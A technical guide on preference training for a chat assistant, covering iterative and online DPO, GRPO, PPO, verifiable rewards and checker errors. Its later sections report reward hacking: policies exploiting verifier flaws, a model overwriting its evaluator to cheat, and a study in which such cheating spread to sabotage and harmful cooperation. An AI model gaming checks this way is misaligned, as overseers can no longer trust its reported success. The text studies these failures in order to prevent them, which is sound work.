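Iterative DPO is the smallest step away from a fixed dataset. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Train a reward model on the preference pairs the team already has.
2. Take a share of the prompts and have the current policy write several responses to each, for example eight.
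3. Score the responses, then pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring for each prompt.
4. Run DPO on these pairs, and return to step 2 with the new policy and the next share of prompts.

If 30,000 prompts are split evenly into three rounds, each round has 10,000 prompts, or about 156 updates at a batch size of 64. The last pairs used in a round were therefore generated by a policy more than 150 updates old.

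Semi-online DPO shortens the rounds by replacing the generating copy every *s* updates. If *s* is 100 and the batch size is the same, the copy answers 6,400 prompts before it is replaced. The first update after a replacement uses fresh responses, and the last uses responses from a copy that is 99 updates behind the model being trained. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) gives the average lag as (*s* − 1)/2, which is 49.5 updates at *s* = 100 and 4.5 at *s* = 10.

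A lag of 50 updates can mean a large or a small change in the policy. In the same paper, the difference between the policy and the copy is the sum of the updates since the last replacement, each multiplied by its learning rate. If the updates point in similar directions, doubling the learning rate doubles the distance the policy travels in the same number of updates. A team that raises its learning rate will therefore probably need a smaller *s*.

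At *s* = 1 the method is online DPO, which builds new pairs for every batch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* places it between DPO and PPO in complexity, because it needs a reward model but not the parts of PPO that predict scores.

The team also has to decide whether to update the reference model along with the generating copy. If it updates both, β limits how far the policy moves from each new reference model but no longer limits its total distance from the SFT model.

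A policy trained on its own fresh responses can learn from good responses only if it sometimes writes them. If it solves a math problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of sets of eight attempts contain a correct solution, and the rest produce no pair. In math runs by Lanchantin and colleagues, training skipped roughly half of the problems in each batch because they yielded no pair. Stored responses from other models can include good ones that the policy rarely or never writes, which is one reason to run offline DPO first.

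### GRPO and PPO

GRPO also generates several responses to each prompt, but it trains on all of them. In the form that Lanchantin and colleagues used, the advantage of a response is its score minus the average score of its group of *N* responses:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

Suppose the assistant writes four replies to a request for travel advice, and the reward model scores them 2, 4, 5 and 9. GRPO subtracts the average score, 5, from each score to get advantages of −3, −1, 0 and +4. Training then raises the probability of every token in the last reply, with a weight of 4, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the first two. The third reply contributes nothing. The second becomes less likely even though it scored higher than the first, because it is still below average.

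Online DPO would pair the reply that scored 9 with the one that scored 2 and discard the others. It would also ignore the size of the gap, so it would train on the same pair if the reward model had given the best reply 29 instead of 9. In GRPO, that change would raise the group average to 10 and make the advantages −8, −6, −5 and +19, so training would suppress the reply that had been neutral. Many implementations also divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which keeps such scores from producing very large updates.

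A checker usually scores correct solutions 1 and incorrect ones 0. If three of eight solutions are correct, the average is 0.375, so each correct solution has an advantage of 0.625 and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.375. If all eight are correct or all are incorrect, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem, just as in DPO.

GRPO is a simplified form of proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO also uses a value function, which is trained to predict the final score at each point in a response. If the predicted score falls from 5 to 3 when the assistant recommends a hotel that doesn't exist, PPO can penalise the tokens that name the hotel and still reward the rest of the reply. GRPO gives all the tokens in a reply the same advantage. However, PPO requires the team to train the value function alongside the policy, and bad predictions can lead PPO to reward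 or penalise the wrong tokens.

PPO also limits how much the policy can change in response to one batch. It divides a token's current probability by its probability when the policy generated it, and stops rewarding changes once this ratio leaves a set range. With a limit of 20%, if a token started at a probability of 0.10, PPO stops rewarding increases beyond 0.12. This allows several updates on the same responses. GRPO's loss contains the same ratio and limit, but the proof that supports their use applies to PPO's token-level advantages, not to a single advantage for the whole response. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore ran GRPO only online.

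### Comparing the methods on math and chat

Lanchantin and colleagues started all their main runs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained separate models for math and chat, then tried some runs that combined the two. For math they used about 261,000 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection, after removing proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems. The answer checker accepted equivalent forms of a number, such as 2/4 and 0.5. For chat they used 1,000 opening prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and scored the replies with the reward model Athene-RM-8B. DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to each prompt, while GRPO used the scores themselves.

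The offline responses all came from the starting model. In the results below, GPT-4o judged the two chat benchmarks.

| Training method | Math500 | NuminaMath test | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
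| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 5 | – | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Every method that refreshed its responses beat offline DPO on every benchmark. The math results showed no clear difference between refreshing after every update and refreshing after every hundred. Standard errors are about five points on AMC23 and a little over one point on Math500, so the order of the top four methods on Math500 means little. The most reliable math result is online DPO's 3.2-point lead over offline DPO on the NuminaMath test set, which has 1,980 problems and standard errors of about half a point. These errors come from sampling many solutions from one trained model. They don't include the variation between repeated training runs, which was about two points on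 an easier benchmark in Li's experiments.

Training on fresh responses seems to matter more in chat than in math, but how much more depends on the judge. Offline DPO gained 6.3 points on Math500, more than half of online DPO's 11.3, but only 7.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, about a quarter of online DPO's 30.8. When an older judge, GPT-4-1106, scored the same models, the starting model won 27.3% of comparisons, offline DPO 53.2% and online DPO 83.1%, so offline DPO achieved nearly half of the gain. The judge also affected how far *s* = 10 trailed online DPO on Arena-Hard, which was seven points with GPT-4o and less than one point with GPT-4-1106.

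In the math experiments, the semi-online and online DPO runs updated the reference model along with the generating copy, but the offline run kept it frozen. An updated reference model constrains training less, which could account for some of the five-point difference on Math500. This explanation doesn't apply to the chat runs, which all kept the reference model frozen.

In chat, the amount of data is the larger concern. With 1,000 prompts, a batch size of 32 and 1,500 updates, a run goes through the prompts 48 times. An online run generates new replies on each pass, while an offline run reuses the same stored replies. Lanchantin and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each run, which protects offline DPO from the worst effects of repetition. Even so, a team with 100,000 stored pairs might find a smaller gap between online and offline training than they did.

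Changes to the loss had little effect by comparison. Lanchantin and colleagues tried a version of DPO that pairs every correct solution with every incorrect one, then combined it with GRPO, and saw no substantial change from either. Increasing GRPO's group from four responses to eight raised the Math500 score from 55.7% to 58.1%, but with twelve responses it was 57.6%.

### Collapse, length drift and loss of variety

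Training on fresh responses can go wrong in ways that offline training rarely does, because the policy's faults feed into its next batch of data. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO runs diverge suddenly. They identified the standard optimiser, Adam, as a likely cause. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size plus a small constant, ε. With ε at 10<sup>−8</sup>, a gradient of 10<sup>−6</sup> still produces 99% of a full step, so the policy keeps changing even when there is almost nothing left to learn. With ε at 10<sup>−4</sup>, the same gradient produces about 1% of a full step. The higher value made the math runs more stable but slower, though a higher learning rate can recover some of the speed.

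Response length drifted in opposite directions in the two domains. In math, the starting model's short solutions were correct more often than its long ones, so early in training the policy could raise its reward by writing less. Some runs shortened responses so much that accuracy fell. This risk was greater when the reference model stayed frozen, which is surprising because a frozen reference model should limit how far the policy changes. In runs that updated the reference model, solutions gradually grew longer.

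In chat, replies grew longer because the reward model favours length. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the training unchanged and chose checkpoints by length-adjusted reward. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, instead change the reward by subtracting a fixed amount per token while training the policy. At 0.001 per token, a reply with 500 extra tokens has to score 0.5 higher to offset the penalty. A team can tune the penalty against its users' preferences.

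Online training also made the math models' responses less varied. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads probability over possible next tokens, and it is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. In math, entropy fell sharply with both DPO and GRPO. It appeared stable in the offline run, but it was measured on stored responses, which could have hidden a fall. The chat models lost less entropy, perhaps because a reward model gives graded scores while a checker gives only pass or fail. A policy with very low entropy writes nearly the same solution eight times, leaving almost no differences to compare. Lanchantin and colleagues tried rewarding entropy directly at several strengths but could not keep it stable.

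They had less trouble with likelihood displacement. In the math runs, the probabilities of the chosen responses did not fall substantially, and adding an SFT term did not help. This may be because a correct and an incorrect solution usually diverge at some step, while Razin and colleagues had many pairs of near-identical refusals.

A team running online DPO on the assistant should therefore plot response length, entropy and the share of prompts that produce no preference pair alongside the reward, because the reward can rise during any of these failures.

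### How old a response can be

The math results suggest that DPO still works with responses up to about 100 updates old. In chat, Lanchantin and colleagues found *s* = 100 too unstable with their settings, which may be because their dataset was small. A full pass through the prompts took only 32 updates, so with *s* at 100 the policy would have trained on the same replies about three times before getting new ones. Most teams have more than 1,000 prompts and could probably set *s* above 10.

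GRPO depends more on where its responses come from. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, and varied the number of updates on each set of responses. Average accuracy fell for all three methods as the number of updates rose from 4 to 16. The paper's correction, which accepts or rejects individual tokens, raised accuracy at every setting but did not remove the decline. It accepted 80% to 95% of tokens even at 16 updates, so most of an old response is still text the current policy would plausibly generate.

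*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) proposes a variant of GRPO that goes much further, generating responses only four times in 4,096 updates. The paper reports the best checkpoint from each run, which is reasonable for a team that can stop training early, but a run could collapse late without lowering its reported score.

*DORA* (2026), a paper on a system that generates and trains at the same time, found no gap in correctness between fresh responses and those one policy version old when it compared them on problems of equal difficulty. Without that adjustment, fresh responses in its logs were correct 58.9% of the time and older ones 55.6%. The older responses were also longer, with a median of 1,495 tokens against 1,015, because a long response is more likely to be unfinished when the policy changes, and hard problems tend to need long responses. This is evidence that slightly old responses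 are no worse in themselves, but pass rates don't show whether the policy learns as much from them.

For a first run with DPO, *s* = 10 is a cautious choice in both domains, and a team can raise it for math once training is stable. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* defines a collapse as an abrupt, severe drop in the average reward on training responses, with validation accuracy as supporting evidence. A team can use this drop as a practical alarm in runs with an automatic checker. In chat, a reward model may keep giving high scores to a policy that is getting worse, so the team also needs to read replies.

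### Why offline training falls behind

The gap is hard to explain. In the simplest case, a team trains a reward model on its stored pairs and then uses it to score new responses. The reward model can't contain any information about people's preferences that the pairs lacked, yet training with it usually works better than running DPO on the pairs.

One explanation is that fresh responses are more informative. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, using a quantity called coverage. They describe each response by a list of features and compare how much those features vary under the ideal policy and under the policy that generates the data. The coverage number *C* is the smallest number by which the generating policy's variation must be multiplied to at least match the ideal policy's in every direction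 of feature space. If the ideal assistant declines requests in many ways and the current one almost never declines, *C* is large, and the team training the assistant needs many samples to find out which ways of declining people prefer.

An offline learner is limited to the coverage of the policy that generated its data, while an online learner improves its coverage during training, because each batch brings the policy closer to the ideal and makes the next batch more useful. Kim and colleagues prove that, to reach an error of ε, an offline learner needs on the order of *C*/ε<sup>2</sup> pairs in the worst case, while online DPO needs about *C* times the logarithm of 1/ε. With ε at 0.01, the multipliers of *C* are 10,000 and 4.6. These figures show how quickly the gap in data requirements can grow as the target error shrinks, but they leave out constants, so they don't predict that online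 DPO needs 2,000 times less data.

The proof covers simple policies that depend linearly on fixed features, and it assumes that each batch is large enough and that labels are drawn from people's true preferences according to the Bradley-Terry model. In practice, teams have a reward model in place of those true preferences. Kim and colleagues note that repeated training on one AI judge's signals can lead to overfitting. They also prove that, in the same setting, a carefully designed mix of responses can reach the goal in two rounds, which is somewhat encouraging for teams that can run only a few.

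Zhang and colleagues emphasise a different cause. Iterative DPO trains a separate preference model, while offline DPO relies on the scores that the policy implies. They argue that the separate model learns preferences more accurately from the same data. In the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, the separate model's output layer has about 2,000 parameters, while the layer that DPO uses to predict tokens has 103 million. To test the effect, they assigned the preference labels at random, so there was nothing to learn. DPO memorised the random labels and drove its training loss almost to zero, while the separate model did no better than guessing.

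DP3O, an offline method, adds a separate preference model to DPO. It trains this model on the stored pairs, then uses it to estimate how likely the chosen response was to be preferred. If the estimate is 70% and DP3O gives it the same weight as the original label, the target probability is 85%, which corresponds to a margin of about 1.7. Ordinary DPO has no such target and treats slight and strong preferences the same way.

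Zhang and colleagues report that DP3O performs comparably to iterative DPO with about 42% less training time (1.55 hours against 2.67). The time saving is clear, but "comparably" is generous given the results of their controlled experiment. The experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on 4,700 prompts and used a larger reward model as a proxy for true human preferences. Averaged over comparisons with the SFT model and with the dataset's chosen responses, the win rates were 63.26% for offline DPO, 67.95% for DP3O and 72.69% for iterative DPO, so DP3O closed about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO.

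In another experiment in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues ran iterative training with the policy's own implicit judgements as labels, and again with DP3O's probabilities. The comparison helps separate the effect of the labels from the effect of iterative training.

| Source of the preference signal | Stored responses | Three rounds of fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| No separate preference model | 63.26 | 66.76 |
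| Separate model, used through DP3O | 67.95 | 74.25 |

Fresh responses added 3.5 points without a separate model and 6.3 points with one. The separate model added 4.7 points with stored responses and 7.5 with fresh ones. In these figures, both changes helped, and each helped more when combined with the other. That makes sense, since a more accurate judge is more useful when it has new responses to judge.

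The results from Lanchantin and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their offline and online runs used the same pipeline, so Athene-RM-8B scored the pairs in both, yet online DPO led by 23.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. Offline DPO also fell behind in math, where no preference model was used. A better preference model can't explain either gap, although differences in the reference model and the amount of data might explain part of them.

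Training on fresh responses can do harm when the preference model that scores them is inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues trained a preference model on data with 45% of the labels flipped, which leaves very little signal. Offline DPO's win rate fell to 37.62%. Iterative DPO's fell to 11.33%, dropping further with each round as the policy moved towards responses that a nearly random model scored highly. With 30% of labels flipped, iterative DPO still had a higher win rate than offline DPO (54.40% against 49.13%), but DP3O had the highest, at 59.60%. A team with noisy labels, such as users' clicks, should improve its reward model before generating new responses.

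Even a good reward model becomes less reliable during training as the policy's responses become less like the data it was trained on. Tang and colleagues found that their preference models became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which uses a small model to label responses for a larger one, concludes that its method may do poorly online unless the small model keeps up with the policy. Training on new responses therefore requires updating the scorer too, at least for chat, whereas a math checker doesn't become less reliable as the policy changes.

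### An experiment to separate the causes

A fair test would start every run from the same SFT model and give each the same prompts, scorer, number of updates and rule for the reference model. It would then change only the responses:

| Run | Who writes the responses | When training uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Online | The current policy | Immediately |
| Shuffled replay | The policy in the online run, saved to disk | In random order |
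| Starting model | The SFT model, with as many different responses as the online run | In random order |

The online run and the shuffled replay train on identical pairs with identical labels, so any advantage of the online run comes from using each response while it still reflects the policy. If the replay does better than training on the starting model's responses, the benefit comes from what the later responses contain. Generating the same number of responses for all three runs removes the advantage that the online chat runs had in Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison. The team would then repeat all three runs with the policy's implicit judgements in place of the reward model, to measure what a separate reward model adds. Further runs on math, with a checker providing the labels, would show how much of the gap remains when the labels are almost always right.

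Tang and colleagues have already run the shuffled replay, using 770-million-parameter models and the IPO loss. On three of their four datasets, it did little better than ordinary offline training, which supports the view that timing matters. On the fourth, which contains conversations from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, the replay came much closer to the online result. This dataset is the most like the assistant's traffic, so the evidence that timing matters is weakest on the data most relevant to a chat team. Mild shuffling did no harm on their data, which is consistent with the good results at *s* = 100 in math.

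Most teams only need to know whether fresh responses would help their own model, and they can find out with a smaller version of the test. After the first DPO run, the team generates one new set of pairs from the DPO model and another of equal size from the SFT model, scores both with the same reward model, and continues training on each from the same checkpoint. If the DPO model's pairs give no more improvement than the SFT model's, the team has little reason yet to build an online system for chat. A clearly larger improvement would justify a second round of iterative DPO, and then semi-online training if the rounds keep improving the model.

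## Automatic checks for code and math, preferences for chat

Training the assistant on either stored or fresh responses requires a way to judge which ones are good. For the 15% of its traffic that is math, a program can compare the final answer with a known one. A judge model would probably make more mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares the two on solutions to 500 math problems. The rule-based checker rejected 52 correct solutions and accepted no wrong ones, while the judge model rejected 81 correct solutions and accepted 168 wrong ones.

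A reward model can make results worse even when it only supplements an automatic check. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) added a reward model's scores to an answer check while training on grade-school math. The check alone gave better results on GSM8K, and adding the scores made the average over other benchmarks noisier.

For chat, automatic checks measure quality less well than human preferences do. A program can confirm that a condolence letter has fewer than 200 words and names the person who died, but a cold, formulaic letter would pass both tests. Training on those tests would teach the assistant only to pass them. A reward model has many faults, but it is trained on people's choices to predict what a reader would prefer.

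The domain is only a rough guide to the right reward. A student who asks a math question may care more about clear working than the answer, and a programmer may want an explanation instead of code. The team has to ask what makes each kind of response good and whether a program can detect it.

### One math prompt and one coding prompt

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is online training in which an automatic check determines the reward. Suppose a training prompt reads: "A shop takes 15% off a coat, then 20% off the reduced price. What fraction of the original price does the customer pay?" The reference answer is 17/25. The policy writes eight solutions, each with its final answer in a marked box. A program extracts the boxed answers and ignores the working.

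Five solutions reach the right value, but one writes it as 0.68 and another as 68/100. The other three add the discounts together and answer 13/20. A checker that only compares text accepts three of the eight. A checker that uses an algebra library can recognise equal values and accept all five. Ettinger and colleagues used one such library, SymPy, for Olmo 3. GRPO then gives the solutions these advantages:

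| Final answer | Number of solutions | Advantage with text matching | Advantage with an equivalence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17/25 | 3 | +0.625 | +0.375 |
| 0.68 | 1 | −0.375 | +0.375 |
| 68/100 | 1 | −0.375 | +0.375 |
| 13/20 | 3 | −0.375 | −0.625 |

With text matching, the update makes two correct solutions less likely.

For code, the check is a set of tests. Suppose the prompt asks for a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. A program extracts the code and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time and memory, because the code might loop forever or delete files. It then calls the function on test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A function that sorts the list and returns the next-to-last item passes the test on [3, 1, 2], where the expected output is 2, but fails on [5, 5, 4], where it returns 5 instead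 of 4.

The reward can be either 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, or the share of tests passed. Ettinger and colleagues tried both. Using the share lets GRPO compare responses when none passes every test, but it also rewards incomplete solutions. If nine out of ten tests use lists without repeated numbers, a function that fails only on repeated numbers scores 0.9.

Neither check covers how the response reached its result. A solution with two errors that cancel out gets full reward, and training reinforces every step in it. This is a false positive if the team wants valid reasoning, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in such checks. It matters for the assistant because its users read the working.

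### Choosing prompts of the right difficulty

How often a group teaches nothing because all its rewards are the same depends on the difficulty of the prompt. If the policy solves a prompt with probability *p*, the chance that eight independent attempts all agree is

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

The chance that all eight responses pass or all eight fail is 0.8% at a pass rate of 50%, 43% at 90%, and 92% at 99%. At 99%, the team would therefore generate eight responses and almost always discard them.

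Groups with mixed results also contribute different amounts. The absolute advantages in a group of eight add up to 14*p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is 3.5 at a 50% pass rate and 1.26 at 90%. A prompt the policy solves 90% of the time therefore has about a third of the weight of one it solves half the time.

Ettinger and colleagues filtered the prompts for their 7-billion-parameter thinking model before training. The starting checkpoint wrote eight responses to each prompt, and they removed any prompt with six or more correct responses (a pass rate above 62.5%). Eight responses give only a rough estimate of the true pass rate. A prompt with a true pass rate of 50% has a 14% chance of being removed, and one at 90% has a 4% chance of being kept. A team with plenty of prompts can accept losing some by chance.

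Prompts with no correct response need more care. If the true pass rate is 5%, all eight attempts fail 66% of the time, and the policy may learn to solve the problem later in the run. Ettinger and colleagues removed only the easy prompts, though they halved the number of prompts from some problem types that were especially hard for the model. A team should read a sample of the prompts with no correct response before dropping any, because a wrong reference answer or an answer the checker can't parse also produces a pass rate of zero.

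Pass rates change during training, so a filter applied at the start becomes outdated. Olmo 3's training code drops groups with identical rewards and keeps sampling prompts until the batch is full. Without this, the number of useful groups per batch shrinks as the policy improves.

Ettinger and colleagues also stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight responses are correct, the one failure has an advantage of −0.875. Dividing by the standard deviation changes that to −2.65, while a failure in an evenly split group becomes −1. The division therefore gives extra weight to prompts the model nearly always or nearly never solves.

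### From Tülu 3 to Olmo 3

Researchers had already used answer checks to improve models' math skills alone. Lambert and colleagues named RLVR and made it a stage in training a general chat model, after SFT and DPO. Their objective kept the usual KL penalty but replaced the reward model's score with a fixed reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 for any other. They trained with PPO on about 30,000 prompts, half math problems and half instructions with constraints that a program could verify.

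The gains from RLVR were modest. For the 8-billion-parameter model, GSM8K rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, MATH from 42.0% to 43.7%, and the instruction-following test IFEval from 81.1% to 82.4%. The average over all benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8, but the safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. At 70 billion parameters, the average rose by only 0.1. Ai2's *Tülu 3* announcement also lists improvements on tasks RLVR had not targeted, but two of the three it names, BIG-Bench Hard and the reading test DROP, gained 0.2 and 0.1 points, too little to count as evidence of transfer.

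Lambert and colleagues also found that a weaker KL penalty let the policy move further from its starting point, and that its average score across all benchmarks usually dropped as it moved. Even when the check for one task is correct, training against it can weaken abilities that the check doesn't measure.

A year later, Olmo 3 extended the stage to code and general chat. It checked math and code with the answer comparison and tests described above. For instructions with up to five constraints, a set of functions gave a reward of 1 only if the response met every constraint. For chat, Qwen3 32B scored each response between 0 and 1, comparing it with a reference answer where one existed.

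Reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter thinking model's instruction-following scores from 75.9% to 88.2% on IFEval and from 28.3% to 41.6% on IFBench. IFBench uses constraints kept out of training, so the model had learned more than a fixed list of constraints. The Instruct model, which answers without long reasoning, gained only 3.8 points on IFEval and 3.0 on IFBench.

Code needed the most preparation, because many collections of programming problems have no usable tests. Ettinger and colleagues had a model rewrite each problem, write a solution and then write test cases. They ran the tests against the solution, kept the problem if the solution passed more than 80% of them, and deleted the tests it failed. This removes many bad tests, but it would not catch a misunderstanding shared by the solution and the tests.

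### When the checker rejects correct answers

Rule-based checkers for math mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three common checkers on responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Nearly every answer the checkers accepted was right, but they rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, and up to 22% on a harder dataset. They rejected more correct answers from strong models than from weak ones, because strong models solve problems whose answers take more complicated forms.

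Checkers reject some correct answers because their mathematical form differs from the reference. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, a model gave the probability 0.028672 and the checker rejected it because the reference was the equal fraction 448/15625. *TinyV* (2025) identifies ordinary words in the response or the reference as the main cause of wrong rejections. A checker also needs a rule for units to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes".

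Checkers also reject many correct answers for trivial reasons. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote about 5,000 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning and ran four checker configurations on the results. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Math-Verify, which Lanchantin and colleagues used for their math experiments, accepted 79.9% in its default setting, and 93% of its failures came from whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. These percentages don't estimate how much reward a training run would lose, because models don't produce the variants equally often. But they show that a team should run the same test, which needs no GPU, on its own checker.

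Xin also found a checker that crashed or timed out on 12.7% of inputs but was right about every equivalent answer it finished checking. If the training code gives crashes a reward of 0, it penalizes the policy for a software fault. The logs should record crashes separately.

A team can recover correct answers that the rules reject by having a model check them again. Huang and colleagues ran the rules first and sent only the rejected responses to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A policy trained with this hybrid averaged 57.3 on six math benchmarks, compared with 55.0 with the rules alone, but training took 25.7% longer.

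Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model to be a better verifier, which made it more accurate on stored responses but worse in training. After about 450 training iterations, the policy was producing answers that consisted of a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, and the verifier accepted them as correct. The measured reward jumped while the true accuracy fell, and training collapsed. A different verifier, which gives a verdict without written reasoning, stayed accurate throughout a similar run. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading response more chances to influence the verdict.

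The strongest reason to keep a judge model out of domains where rules work well is that training can favour unusual responses that the judge wrongly accepts. Large judges can be very accurate on ordinary responses. GPT-4o, for example, agreed almost perfectly with human annotators when Huang and colleagues gave it the reference answer. But in a study by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a single symbol or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:" was enough to make GPT-4o accept a response 14.6% of the time on average, and Llama-3-70B 80.6%.

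### When wrong answers pass

An occasional wrong verdict does less damage than one might expect if it is random. Let ρ<sup>+</sup> be the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts and ρ<sup>−</sup> the share of correct ones it rejects. A correct response earns 1 − ρ<sup>−</sup> on average and a wrong one earns ρ<sup>+</sup>, so the difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only the difference *J* matters, which is the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A checker that rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.85, and training should progress at about 85% of full speed. At *J* = 0 the reward contains no information about correctness, and below that it favours wrong answers.

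Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% were flipped.

Results from Qwen models also need some caution. Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with real rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model may have seen the test problems in pretraining, since it can complete many of them when given only the first 60% of the text. A team that builds on a Qwen model should include a run with random rewards and test on problems published after the model was released.

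Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues (2026) built a checker for arithmetic tasks that also rewarded wrong responses containing the word "python". Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the same kind of error occurred only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. A checker's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to its safety, which depends more on whether some feature of a response reliably earns undeserved reward and whether the policy is likely to produce that feature by chance.

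Xin found an error of this reliable kind in a checker that allows a relative difference of 0.01%. The checker rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer above that. A policy would gain little by exploiting this, but a team training on counting problems with large answers would reward off-by-one mistakes.

### Code that passes the tests without solving the task

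Test suites' mistakes are usually to accept wrong programs, because the tests only cover the cases someone thought of. Gupta and Joshi report an audit by Rajan (2026) of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

Weak tests alone don't always harm training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), training on the weak tests of a basic Python benchmark inflated the reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on held-out tests. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps. The gaps in the tests differed from problem to problem, so the policy had no general exploit to learn.

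A policy with access to the tests can cheat by overwriting the test file or making the program report success before the tests run. In experiments by Wu and Tang (2026), a small model that could overwrite its evaluator ended up cheating in 99.9% of its responses and solved the problem in only 1.2%. Cheating was most likely when honest solutions rarely earned a reward, which is another reason to avoid prompts that are far too hard.

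The habit can also come from SFT data. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on a set of solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests can also start to misbehave in other tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat, and it also became more willing to cooperate with malicious requests, reason about harmful goals and sabotage code. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts restored good behaviour in chat but not in tasks where the model acted on its own. Good chat replies from the assistant would therefore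 not prove that code training had done no harm. Because the researchers supplied the information about cheating, the study doesn't show how often the problem would arise without it.

Three measures worked. The most direct was to prevent the cheating, and another was to extend safety training beyond chat. The third was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheats, but the cheating no longer spreads to other behaviour, apparently because the model stops associating it with bad behaviour in general.

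A chat team should start by preventing exploits. The code under test should not have access to the test files, and some tests should use inputs that never appear in the prompt. Gupta and Joshi report that tighter graders for tool-using agents cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without reducing success on the tasks. Asking a model to write better tests is less reliable. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of such tests rejected the known correct solution, so the team should first run each new test against a solution it trusts.

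During training, the team can run a larger, separate test suite on a sample of responses at every checkpoint. Huang and colleagues did the equivalent for math by having GPT-4o judge responses to 1,000 training prompts. If the training reward keeps rising while the separate score stays flat or falls, the team should stop and read the responses.

### Rubrics and judges for the middle ground

Many chat requests combine requirements that a program can check with others that need judgment. Suppose a user asks for a warm reply to a complaint, in under 120 words, that gives the refund date. A program can count the words and find the date, but only a person or a model can judge the warmth. Adding the scores would let a very warm reply make up for a missing date, so it is safer to count the warmth score only when the reply passes both checks.

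Requiring every constraint at once makes a prompt harder. If the policy meets each of five constraints 80% of the time, independently, it meets all five 33% of the time, which is a useful difficulty for GRPO. At 50% each, it meets all five only 3% of the time, and most groups of eight responses provide no training signal because all eight fail.

For advice and long factual answers, teams increasingly use rubrics. A rubric is a list of specific criteria for one prompt, each with a weight, and a judge model decides whether the response meets each one. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met:

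$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the response meets criterion *i* and 0 otherwise, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight. Suppose a user asks whether to choose a fixed or variable mortgage rate. The rubric might give 3 points for explaining the difference, 2 for asking how long the user plans to stay in the home, 2 for mentioning early repayment fees and 3 for not claiming to know future rates. A reply that does everything except ask about the user's plans scores 0.8.

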